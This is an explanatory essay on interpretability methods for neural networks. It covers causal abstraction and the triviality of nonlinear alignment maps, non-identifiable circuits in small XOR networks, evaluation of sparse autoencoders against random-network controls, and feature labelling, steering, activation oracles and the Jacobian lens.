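Geiger and colleagues accept that calling this an error means preferring the less accurate match. They suggest the preference might be justified if the wider system treats the response as a mistake and tends to correct it, or because simpler algorithms usually predict better. Neither reason is part of the definition of causal abstraction.

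### Scoring the swaps

Researchers test a match with interchange interventions. As the network processes one input, they take the part thought to correspond to a variable in the algorithm and replace its value with the one it has on another input. They make the same swap for the variable in the algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm then give the same output.

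The shapes-and-faces network has 16 possible inputs, which makes 256 ordered pairs. Swapping *h₃* and *h₄* gives the right answer for all 256, an accuracy of 100%. But in half of the pairs, the two inputs have the same value of *F*, so the answer shouldn't change, and a swap that did nothing would score 50%. If the inputs agreed on *F* in 90% of pairs, doing nothing would score 90%, so the accuracy means little without the do-nothing score for comparison.

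The score is also a weaker test than the equation, because it normally compares only the final answers and not the rest of the computation.

In a trained network, an algorithm's variables rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network on a task like the shapes-and-faces one and looked for the obvious algorithm inside it. They couldn't match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons, but they found a match after rotating the space of activations, which means describing each activation by its position along a new set of perpendicular directions.

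Distributed alignment search, the method they used, learns the rotation without changing the network's weights. Training adjusts the rotation so that swapping a few of the new coordinates makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs held out from training.

The alignment map has two stages. It first uses an invertible function to express the activations in new coordinates, then assigns some of those coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't specify what kind of function the first stage may use.

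### A circuit with no step for the faces

New coordinates can make a system appear to perform a computation that it didn't seem to perform before. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes whether the shapes match, *S*, and separately computes the answer, *R*, directly from all four inputs. It then copies *R* to the output. It has no step that checks whether the faces match.

But we can define a new variable that is 1 when *S = R* and 0 otherwise. When the answer is "yes", the faces must match if the shapes match and differ if the shapes differ. So the new variable always has the same value as *F*. The coordinates (*S*, *F*) contain the same information as (*S*, *R*), and in these coordinates the circuit matches the obvious algorithm.

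The interventions on the circuit, however, look more like installing part of the algorithm than finding it. In the algorithm, setting *S* to 0 is a single change that also affects the answer. In the circuit, we have to fix *S* and also replace the rule for *R* with one that ignores the shapes and is true exactly when the faces don't match.

### Rocks and walls

Philosophers had a similar worry before anyone applied it to trained networks. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, on a naive account of computation, a rock carries out every program of a certain simple kind. Over a few seconds, the rock passes through slightly different physical states. If a program goes from state A to state B and back to A, we can label the rock's successive states "A", "B" and "A", so that the rock goes through all the program's steps. In 1992 John Searle made much the same argument about the wall behind him, which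 he thought must contain some pattern of moving molecules that matched the word processor WordStar.

David Chalmers replied that carrying out a program takes more than going through the right sequence once. The program also determines what would have happened with a different input, which Putnam's labels don't cover. Chalmers also required the program's states to have several components, each with its own counterpart in the physical system, and the right causal relations between those counterparts. A rock doesn't meet this standard under any ordinary labelling.

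Causal abstraction looks like a precise version of Chalmers's reply. The equation covers what would happen under interventions, and each variable needs its own coordinates.

### Every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this isn't enough. If the alignment map can use any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

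- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm: there is a separate unit for each variable, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task, giving the correct answer to every input.

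"Any algorithm" here means any that gives the correct answers, however strange its steps. The match holds for the kind of swaps researchers normally make, which use values from real inputs or from other such swaps.

Most of these assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the assumption about different activations, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about possible answers can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice. Few real networks are correct on every input, though many come close on a narrow task.

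The proof is long, but a silly algorithm for choosing between "is" and "are" shows roughly how it works. The algorithm first checks whether the sentence has an even number of letters. It then sets a variable *Q* to 1 if "the number of letters is even" and "the subject is singular" are both true or both false, and to 0 otherwise. It uses the letter check and *Q* to work out whether the subject is singular, then chooses the verb. "The man with the children" has 21 letters and a singular subject, so *Q* is 0 and the answer is "is". Changing *Q* to 1 should change the answer to "are".

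We wouldn't expect a language model to compute *Q*. But if every sentence produces a different activation, the alignment map can in effect identify the sentence from its activation, compute *Q* by counting letters, and store the result in a separate coordinate. If we then change *Q* to 1, the map has to turn the new coordinates back into an activation, and it can return one that leads to "are", since we have assumed that such an activation exists. The network will then behave exactly as the algorithm requires, even though the map, not the network, computed *Q*.

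This is the old objection that a powerful probe might compute a property itself rather than detect it in the network. Intervening doesn't remove the objection, because the alignment map can both read the activation and determine what replaces it.

### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could learn one from data, using three kinds of map. The first left the neurons as they were, the second rotated the activations, and the third was a reversible neural network, which can transform the activations in complicated, nonlinear ways.

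They began with a small network trained to compare two pairs, which it did with over 99% accuracy. With the reversible network as the map, the match to the obvious algorithm was close to perfect in every layer. With rotations as the map, the match was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. From the rotations alone, researchers might have concluded that the third layer no longer kept the two comparisons apart.

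The more flexible maps didn't match every algorithm. One algorithm copied the first object and then computed the answer in a single step, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small to match it, because the object's identity seemed to be present in the activations. The theorem guarantees that a match exists, but a particular kind of map may not be able to learn it.

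They then ran the method on copies of the network with random weights. The most flexible map reached more than 80% in the best of five runs.

The results for language models were more striking. These were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was the same kind as in Makelov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear.

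Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. With the flexible map, the algorithm matched models of every size, including those that didn't learn it. For models with random weights, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% at every size. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before.

The theorem doesn't explain these results, because it assumes a network that solves the task, which an untrained model doesn't do. The equation has to hold for ordinary inputs even when nobody changes anything inside the network. In that case the algorithm gives the right name and the untrained model doesn't, so the algorithm can't be a causal abstraction of the model. A perfect score on swaps therefore doesn't guarantee that the definition holds even in this simplest case. Since the untrained model hadn't learned the task, the map must have learned to supply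 the answers during its own training.

The random-network control is therefore especially useful here, because if an algorithm matches an untrained network perfectly, a perfect match with the trained network is not evidence of what it learned.

### Many explanations of a tiny network

Even much simpler maps can leave many matches. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

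We can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. We could check that at least one of the inputs is 1 (OR) but not both (AND). Or we could check whether only the left input is 1 or only the right input is 1. These algorithms always give the same answers but have different intermediate variables, so the contents we assign to the neurons would depend on which algorithm we matched to the network.

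Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logical step consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

One neuron can match several algorithms. For example, if a neuron adds two binary inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we read both 1 and 2 as true, and AND if we read only 2 as true.

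They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each fitted. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. So the causal test narrowed the possibilities, but it didn't identify a single algorithm or location.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four functions.

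These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree about which algorithm the network runs. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network could contain two copies of a computation, and then both explanations would be true. Explanations that fit different algorithms to the network are harder to reconcile.

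It is also unclear how much of this applies to large language models, which have far more neurons but also perform far more tasks. The one larger network that Méloux and colleagues examined classified images of handwritten 0s and 1s. They searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that worked.

### Why should the map be linear?

The most common way to avoid trivial matches is to allow only linear maps, usually rotations. Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem doesn't apply under this restriction. But the restriction isn't part of causal abstraction, so we need some reason to think the network represents the algorithm's variables linearly.

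One reason is that later layers can easily use information in a linear form, which is also the usual argument for linear probes. There is also some empirical evidence, since researchers have matched variables linearly in tasks involving arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear form in a pretrained language model. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the searches used linear methods, which would have missed such a variable.

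Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, are known to break the rule. In 2024, Csordás and others trained some to repeat lists of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the list as the distance along that direction. If the same symbol appeared twice, both occurrences lay along the same line, so no rotation could separate them.

Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some maps link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers were looking for. In one case, the map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

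Two numbers are enough to show how this can happen. Let *g* be 1 for a male subject and −1 for a female one, and let *n* be 1 for singular and −1 for plural. The verb depends only on *n*. We can describe the same activation by *g* and *n − g*, which add up to *n*. For "The women", *g* is −1 and *n − g* is 0. If we change *g* to 1 and keep *n − g* at 0, *n* becomes 1 and the verb becomes singular. Gender appears to control the verb only because changing *g* while holding *n − g* fixed also changes *n*.

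Allowing only rotations would rule out this particular description, because the new coordinates aren't at right angles. But *Parasite Features* also finds that rotations fail to recover meaningful representations in tasks that need more flexible maps. The diagonal swap in Makelov and colleagues' work showed that a single direction can mislead too.

Allowing only linear changes of coordinates rules out the most extravagant matches, but it doesn't guarantee that only one will be left. In the XOR experiments, Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to groups of neurons without rotating the activations, and many mappings still passed.

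### Why not prefer the simplest map?

We could instead allow any map but prefer simple ones. The map's simplicity can't be the only criterion, because the simplest map changes nothing and matches the network to itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. So we have to weigh the simplicity of the map against the simplicity of the algorithm, and there is no agreed way to do this. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should really reject an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node.

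The circuit with no step for the faces is also a problem for this view. Its map only checks whether *S* and *R* are equal, which is about as simple as a nonlinear map can be.

A map's simplicity is more useful for comparing networks. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most flexible map was nearly 100% accurate throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Simpler nonlinear maps reached 100% later in training. Rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

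This suggests that training puts the variable into a form that simple maps can use. Comparing maps of different complexity at different stages of training gives much better evidence of learning than a single high score. Even then, the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have computed part of the answer themselves.

### Predicting what the network will do next

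A better test might be whether the match still works on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible map on sentences with one set of names. The map worked on new sentences with those names, but its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. It had learned more than a list of sentences, but not a rule about the order of any two names.

The shapes-and-faces network also shows that an algorithm can match a network on all the original inputs and fail on new ones. The two match on every input made of 0s and 1s. But if shapes and faces can vary by degrees, the shapes could be 1 and 0 and the faces 0.001 and 0. Both pairs differ, so the algorithm gives "yes". The network's output is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008, which means "no". They disagree in this way whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other.

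Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others that made such predictions for language models using only linear maps. In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two numbers. Researchers can locate the variables using ordinary prices, then change the currency to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Knowing where the variables were helped predict how well the models would do on such variants, including cases where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, a model answered correctly when it applied the algorithm it already used to the new input.

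If a match predicts the network's mistakes on inputs that weren't used to find it, we have good reason to think it describes something the network does. This is probably the best of the replies, since it doesn't require us to know in advance what form the variables take. But several matches could pass the same test, especially if the new inputs are much like the old ones. We also can't tell from the currency result how nonlinear maps would have done.

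### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues keep their definition of carrying out an algorithm despite the triviality theorem. They are inclined to accept that a network implements any algorithm that matches it under some reversible change of coordinates. In principle, we could use even a contrived match to work out how to change the network's behaviour in any way the algorithm allows. They think we could ask for little more if we only wanted to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs.

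However, we nearly always want more. We see only a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know about the rest. We may also want to predict how the network will change with further training. Tasks such as "summarise this text" have no complete list of inputs and correct answers. Geiger and colleagues argue that, for these purposes, it matters how the network implements the algorithm.

They imagine a child who can do the shapes-and-faces task and then sees arrows in place of faces. If she has a general way of checking whether two things match, we should expect her to apply it to arrows. If she fails, we should conclude that the inner state we found represented sameness at most within a narrower range. A child whose mind works like the circuit with no step for the faces might do just as well on the original task, but she would have no separate check to reuse, so we would have less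 reason to expect her to succeed with arrows.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that causal role alone is not enough to explain generalisation, and that we must also understand how the system learns. They reason that a match will predict new behaviour only if it uses states native to the way the system works, and that learning shapes those states. They point to evidence that networks and people both tend to learn compressed solutions, and that in some networks a general algorithm gradually replaces memorised answers during training. This tendency would explain why simple algorithms often predict well, but it does not guarantee that they will. The form of a network's states may also differ between kinds of system and task, in which case no single restriction on alignment maps would suit them all.

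## Labels for features that were found, not looked for

In the work on grammatical number, Othello and truth, researchers chose a concept and then tested whether the network represented it, so they could find only concepts they had thought to look for. Researchers can instead split a network's activations into parts automatically and then work out what each part represents.

If researchers start with a direction, look at the sentences that activate it and choose a name to suit them, the name is bound to fit those sentences, so they need other evidence that it is right. If they instead predict that a direction carries whether the subject is singular or plural, the prediction can fail, so its success counts as evidence.

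### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common tool for splitting activations is the sparse autoencoder, which Tiwari and colleagues used to take apart their truth probe. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can have more concept directions than an activation has numbers, because only a few concepts are present at once. The autoencoder approximates an activation **x** as

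***x** ≈ **b** + z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ*

Here **b** is a fixed list of numbers called the bias, each **d** is a direction, and each *z* is a weight that sets how much of that direction to add. The weights can't be negative, and for any one activation nearly all of them are zero. The directions are the features, and a feature is active when its weight is above zero.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each activation vector has 2,304 numbers, and each autoencoder had 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

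An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder computes the weights: it multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias, and in the simplest design turns any negative result into zero. The decoder adds up the directions in those proportions. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

*loss = squared distance between **x** and its approximation + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)*

The left-hand term rewards accuracy, and the right-hand term rewards using few features and small weights. The number *λ* sets the balance between them. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the *k* largest weights.

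The autoencoder's loss has no term for concepts, and it can favour features that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network represents "plural" as (1,0) and "past tense" as (0,1), so that a sentence with both has the activation (1,1). An autoencoder with those two directions needs two weights of 1, for a total of 2. With a third direction, (1,1)/√2, it could produce the same activation from a single weight of about 1.41, and the loss favours the smaller total. An autoencoder with spare features will therefore tend to learn one for "plural and past tense", even if the network always handles the two separately.

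### From examples to a name

Nobody can name 73,728 features by hand, so researchers usually use a language model to name them. Korznikov and colleagues picked 200 features at random from each autoencoder and collected up to 15 of the passages that activated each feature most strongly. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a short description of what the passages had in common, such as "math expressions". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini used the description to classify 100 test passages by whether they activated the feature, which 50 of them did. The score is the proportion it classified correctly.

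This test has other versions. In "fuzzing", the researchers mark some words in each passage, and the language model judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. In "simulation", which is older and takes more compute, the model predicts how active the feature will be on each word, and the score depends on how well the predictions correlate with the actual values.

These scores make a name testable, which is a clear improvement on reading a few examples. But a name can score well even when most of the passages that seem to fit it don't activate the feature. Suppose a name allows the second model to recognise 90% of the passages that activate a feature and to reject 90% of those that don't, for a score of 90%. If the feature is active on one passage in a thousand, then out of a million passages the model will correctly pick out 900 of the 1,000 that activate it and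 wrongly pick out 99,900 of the others. Fewer than 1% of the passages it picks out would activate the feature.

The inactive passages are also easy to reject if researchers choose them at random. For the feature that was active on documents about lawsuits, almost any random passage would be about something else, so the labels "lawsuits", "the word 'plaintiff'" and "formal legal prose" would all score well. The test would give researchers little basis for choosing between them.

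A name can also depend on which texts the researchers search. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. According to the summary in Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026), the apparent meaning of a neuron changed with the dataset used to identify it, possibly because the neuron responded to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron that responded to both dates and song titles might look like a history neuron in an encyclopedia and a music neuron in a collection of reviews. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such meanings, but it still makes sense to test a feature's name on a different kind of text from the one used to choose it.

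### Good names for features of random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-network control to this whole procedure. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a version of Llama 3.1 70B name 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored the names by fuzzing.

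To create a case in which naming should fail, they also took the trained model and gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the model had no consistent way to tell words apart. Names for the features found in this case scored close to chance. But in the largest model, names for features of the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained one.

The names can still be accurate. A network with random weights processes the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to the word "river", and "the word 'river'" is an accurate name for it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained models, but it was generally lower in the random ones and didn't increase, so most of their features seem to have responded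 to one token or a few. A good score therefore shows that someone can describe when a feature is active, which is possible even if the network has learned nothing.

The scores do sometimes separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap in the smallest models, and they cite a 2023 study by Bricken and others in which the scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In work on chess, autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because particular words and topics are already rare in the input, so an autoencoder can find something sparse even after random layers.

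### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and never changed. In another, the directions started random and could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). In a third, the encoder's weights were random, which largely fixed what each feature would respond to.

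| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Variance explained is 1 for a perfect approximation and 0 for one no better than always giving the average. The editing score measures whether researchers can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The two columns come from different autoencoder designs. Names for features whose directions were kept near random ones scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 after full training.

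A feature that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction can still learn a lot, which makes these near-ties less surprising. Let **r** be the starting direction and **t** a direction at right angles to it that would fit the data better. The feature can move to 0.8**r** + 0.6**t**, which has a cosine of 0.6 with **t**. By comparison, a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any chosen target.

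The stricter versions did clearly worse in the table. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the names scored above 0.7, so the naming score falls when training can't determine what a feature responds to. The exception was a test of how well a single feature could detect a concept such as positive sentiment, where random directions scored 0.70, the same as full training. With so many features to choose from, one will often match the concept by luck. The encoder in that version could also still learn when to activate each feature, and both this test and the naming score depend only on when features activate.

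Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is more worrying because the correct features were known. They built each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions, and one of them matched only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. So an autoencoder can reproduce activations quite well without finding the directions that make them up, though how often this happens in language models is unknown. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism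 of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

### Another run, another set of features

A second autoencoder trained on the same activations often doesn't find the same features as the first, though it should if those features are parts of the network. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a 2025 study of Llama-3-8B by Paulo and Belrose, in which two runs that differed only in their random starting point shared about 30% of their features.

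Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to a feature in the other run was at least 0.7. They ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions, and found that the most important features could be the least reproducible. In five of their ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

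They traced this to a few enormous values that occur in many language models. In the middle layers, these values can make 70–99.9% of the variation in activations lie along a single direction. An autoencoder can reproduce that direction with one feature, or with several that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Each run finds a different combination. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and damages the model, which makes the feature look important.

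The remedy is to remove that direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The features researchers are most likely to study can therefore be made fairly stable. Across the whole dictionary, however, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so many features still depended on the run.

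Changing the size of the autoencoder also changes the features. In a larger one, a single feature may split into several narrower ones. A general feature can also stop activating in cases that a specialised feature covers, which researchers call absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for plural nouns and another for the word "children". If the direction for "children" already includes the plural direction, training favours using it alone because fewer features are then active. The plural feature will then be inactive on "The children", and someone who relied on its name might conclude that the model had not represented the plural. In 2025 Leask and others reported that no basic set of features stays the same across all sizes.

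None of this means the features are arbitrary. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others, which found that groups of features span largely the same spaces from run to run, even when the individual features differ. Two autoencoders may divide the same space differently. If so, there is good evidence that the network varies across the space as a whole, but a feature's name partly describes how one autoencoder happened to divide it.

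### Names from people's labels

One way to improve on automatic names is to compare features with labels people have already given the data. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues did this with image networks in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). A concept may be split across several features, so they searched for a small group in which at least one feature was active whenever the concept was present. They scored each group on how many cases of the concept it caught and how many other cases it wrongly included, then subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder.

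They then made pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. When the stripes appear, the features matched to stripes should become active and those matched to a plain belly should switch off. In their checks, only these two scores reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger autoencoders matched the human labels better but tended to respond less accurately to the altered images, so a moderate size worked best.

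These pairs separate a concept from whatever usually accompanies it, as do the passages that fit only one reading of the lawsuit feature. Random examples rarely do this. But someone must have labelled the concept first, which brings back the problem of finding only what people thought to look for.

Jørgensen and Hansen matched features in language models to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They then steered the model with the matched features to see whether it would write about the topic. An earlier benchmark had found that simple methods steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. With the tags as labels, steering came close to fine-tuning, though prompting still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, screened out features with little effect on the output, and chose the steering strength separately for each. Their result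 therefore shows that some features' names predict what the features can do, but not how common this is.

### What a feature responds to and what it does

A name based on the inputs that activate a feature may not describe how the feature changes the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example from Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". One method ranked features by how they vary with the output. Removing the feature ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish" from 34.9%, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They chose this example after the main analysis to illustrate the point, but their proof is general.

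The proof starts from the fact that observation can't show how the output would change in a direction along which real activations never vary. We can change any function from activations to outputs by adding a term that is zero on every observed activation but grows in such a direction. This leaves every correlation between activations and outputs the same, but the effect of pushing an activation in that direction can now be anything. In Makelov and colleagues' two-number case, for example, the second number never varied on real inputs, but changing it affected the verb.

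Researchers with access to the network can calculate how sensitive its output is to a small change. In 91–97% of the cases where removing a single feature had some effect, this calculation correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down. Predictions based on a linear probe were right in 17–35%. The proof is especially relevant here because Guo and colleagues compared groups of at most eleven prompts, which cover only a few of the directions in which an activation can move. More varied prompts would narrow the gap but might not close it.

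Steering a feature at one strength might not be enough to confirm its name either. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The passages that activated it most suggested the name "AI self-disclaimer", for remarks such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its replies to questions about itself. If the feature caused disclaimers, increasing it should have kept them frequent. But at a strength of 500 the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, and at 1,000 the disclaimers disappeared. In Gemma-2-2B, reducing a similar feature made the model write as "we" instead of giving the disclaimer.

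These are large changes. The activations while Qwen was writing its reply had an average length of about 840, and a strength of 500 is more than half of that. Few of the philosophical replies were fully coherent, and a search through 50 of Qwen's top features found no other clear case. A feature's behavior when forced far beyond its usual range may also be weak evidence of what it does on ordinary text. The result is mainly a reason not to treat one successful steering run as proof that a name is right.

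Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three Qwen features named "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three together sometimes replaced the content with placeholders. By a strict test, this happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they made equally large changes in random directions. The names give no reason to expect damage to a soup recipe. The features may do something together that their names don't describe, though the rate is too low to show that recipes depend on them.

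Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether a feature has the same effect in every context. They removed one feature at a time from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. If a feature always pushed the model towards the same words, these changes would all lie along one line, but they rarely did.

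This is partly because some features seem to help with an operation instead of carrying a fixed piece of information. Hoang and colleagues call these pointer-like. One of their tasks gives the model a string of random words in which a short sequence occurs twice, and the model has to copy the word that followed it the first time. A feature that helps with copying would favour "enlarged" in one prompt and an unrelated word in the next. The effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects with a simple structure, but even these usually varied along several directions.

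A feature's name can be right even if its effect on the output varies. Even an ideal feature for a plural subject would favour "are" in one sentence, "were" in another and "walk" in a third. These changes have little in common as lists of words, but they follow a clear grammatical pattern. It would be better to name a feature like this after the rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, such as "makes the verb agree with a plural subject" or "copies what came next last time", than to list either the inputs or the outputs.

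### Asking a model to read the activation

Researchers can also skip the features and train a language model to answer questions about an activation directly. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model an activation oracle. The oracle receives an activation in one of its early layers, along with a question in ordinary English, and writes an answer. The paper reports that these models can answer kinds of question not included in their training, including questions about knowledge added to a model by fine-tuning.

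This is more flexible than a fixed list of names, because the interpreter can ask follow-up questions and the answer can be a sentence. But Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes the approach as non-mechanistic, meaning it doesn't break the activation into parts whose role anyone could test. The oracle is also a capable language model, so a fluent answer may come from its own knowledge rather than from the activation.

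*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether a describer needs the activation by giving it the original text instead. On some of the tasks used to evaluate such systems, the describer did just as well. Success on those tasks is therefore not evidence that it can read activations, because the text alone is enough to answer them.

As with probes, the information may already have been in the sentence, so a description is useful only if it shows what the network did with the sentence. A fair test therefore needs a question whose answer depends on the network. For example, we could fine-tune a model on the claim that an invented person lives in Lisbon, then ask the describer where that person lives. The answer is in neither the prompt nor the describer's general knowledge, so the describer would have to get it from the activation.

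Another shortcut is for an oracle to recover the text from the activation and answer from that. A post titled *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples for activation oracles ask for words before or after a given position, which would plausibly make the oracles good at recovering text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that this shortcut explained many of their apparent successes. The oracles' answers were also often too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers asked for details, the oracles confidently made them up. *Building better activation oracles* has since introduced new versions and a broader set of tests, but describes the gains in capability as marginal.

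### Words a model is disposed to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which takes its labels from the model's own vocabulary and needs no second model to write them. The method, called the Jacobian lens, starts with a small change to an activation at one layer. It measures how this would change the activations in the final layer, at the same position and at every later one. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix *J* for the layer. To read an activation **h**, we multiply it by *J* and apply the model's usual last step:

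*word scores = softmax(W × norm(J**h**))*

Here *W* gives each token its score, "norm" is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted, but the readout included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply.

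Each token gets its own direction in this way. The paper calls the activations that can be built from a few of these directions the J-space, and claims that it functions like a workspace: the model can report what is there, hold it in mind on request, reason with it, and use it for many purposes, while most of its processing happens elsewhere. (The comparison is with a theory of conscious access in the brain, but the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.)

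The readout alone would show only that the model is more likely to produce the words after such an activation. To test whether the model also uses these states, the researchers altered them. They could swap the amounts of two words in an activation and leave everything at right angles to those two directions unchanged. If a model is silently using one country to work out a capital, swapping that country for another should change the capital it gives. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning.

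If a model reasons with the same states it uses for speech, changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts. In another experiment, researchers tested this by training a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in the J-space. Removing the states for those words largely undid the improvement. This is good evidence that what the model is disposed to say is linked to what it does.

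The boundaries of the J-space are less certain. There are more token directions than dimensions, so the same activation can be built from them in many ways, and the paper calls its limit on the number of directions somewhat arbitrary. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and the basic method can't name a concept that takes several tokens to write. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which helps show that the readouts aren't specific to Claude but doesn't test the larger claims about reasoning.

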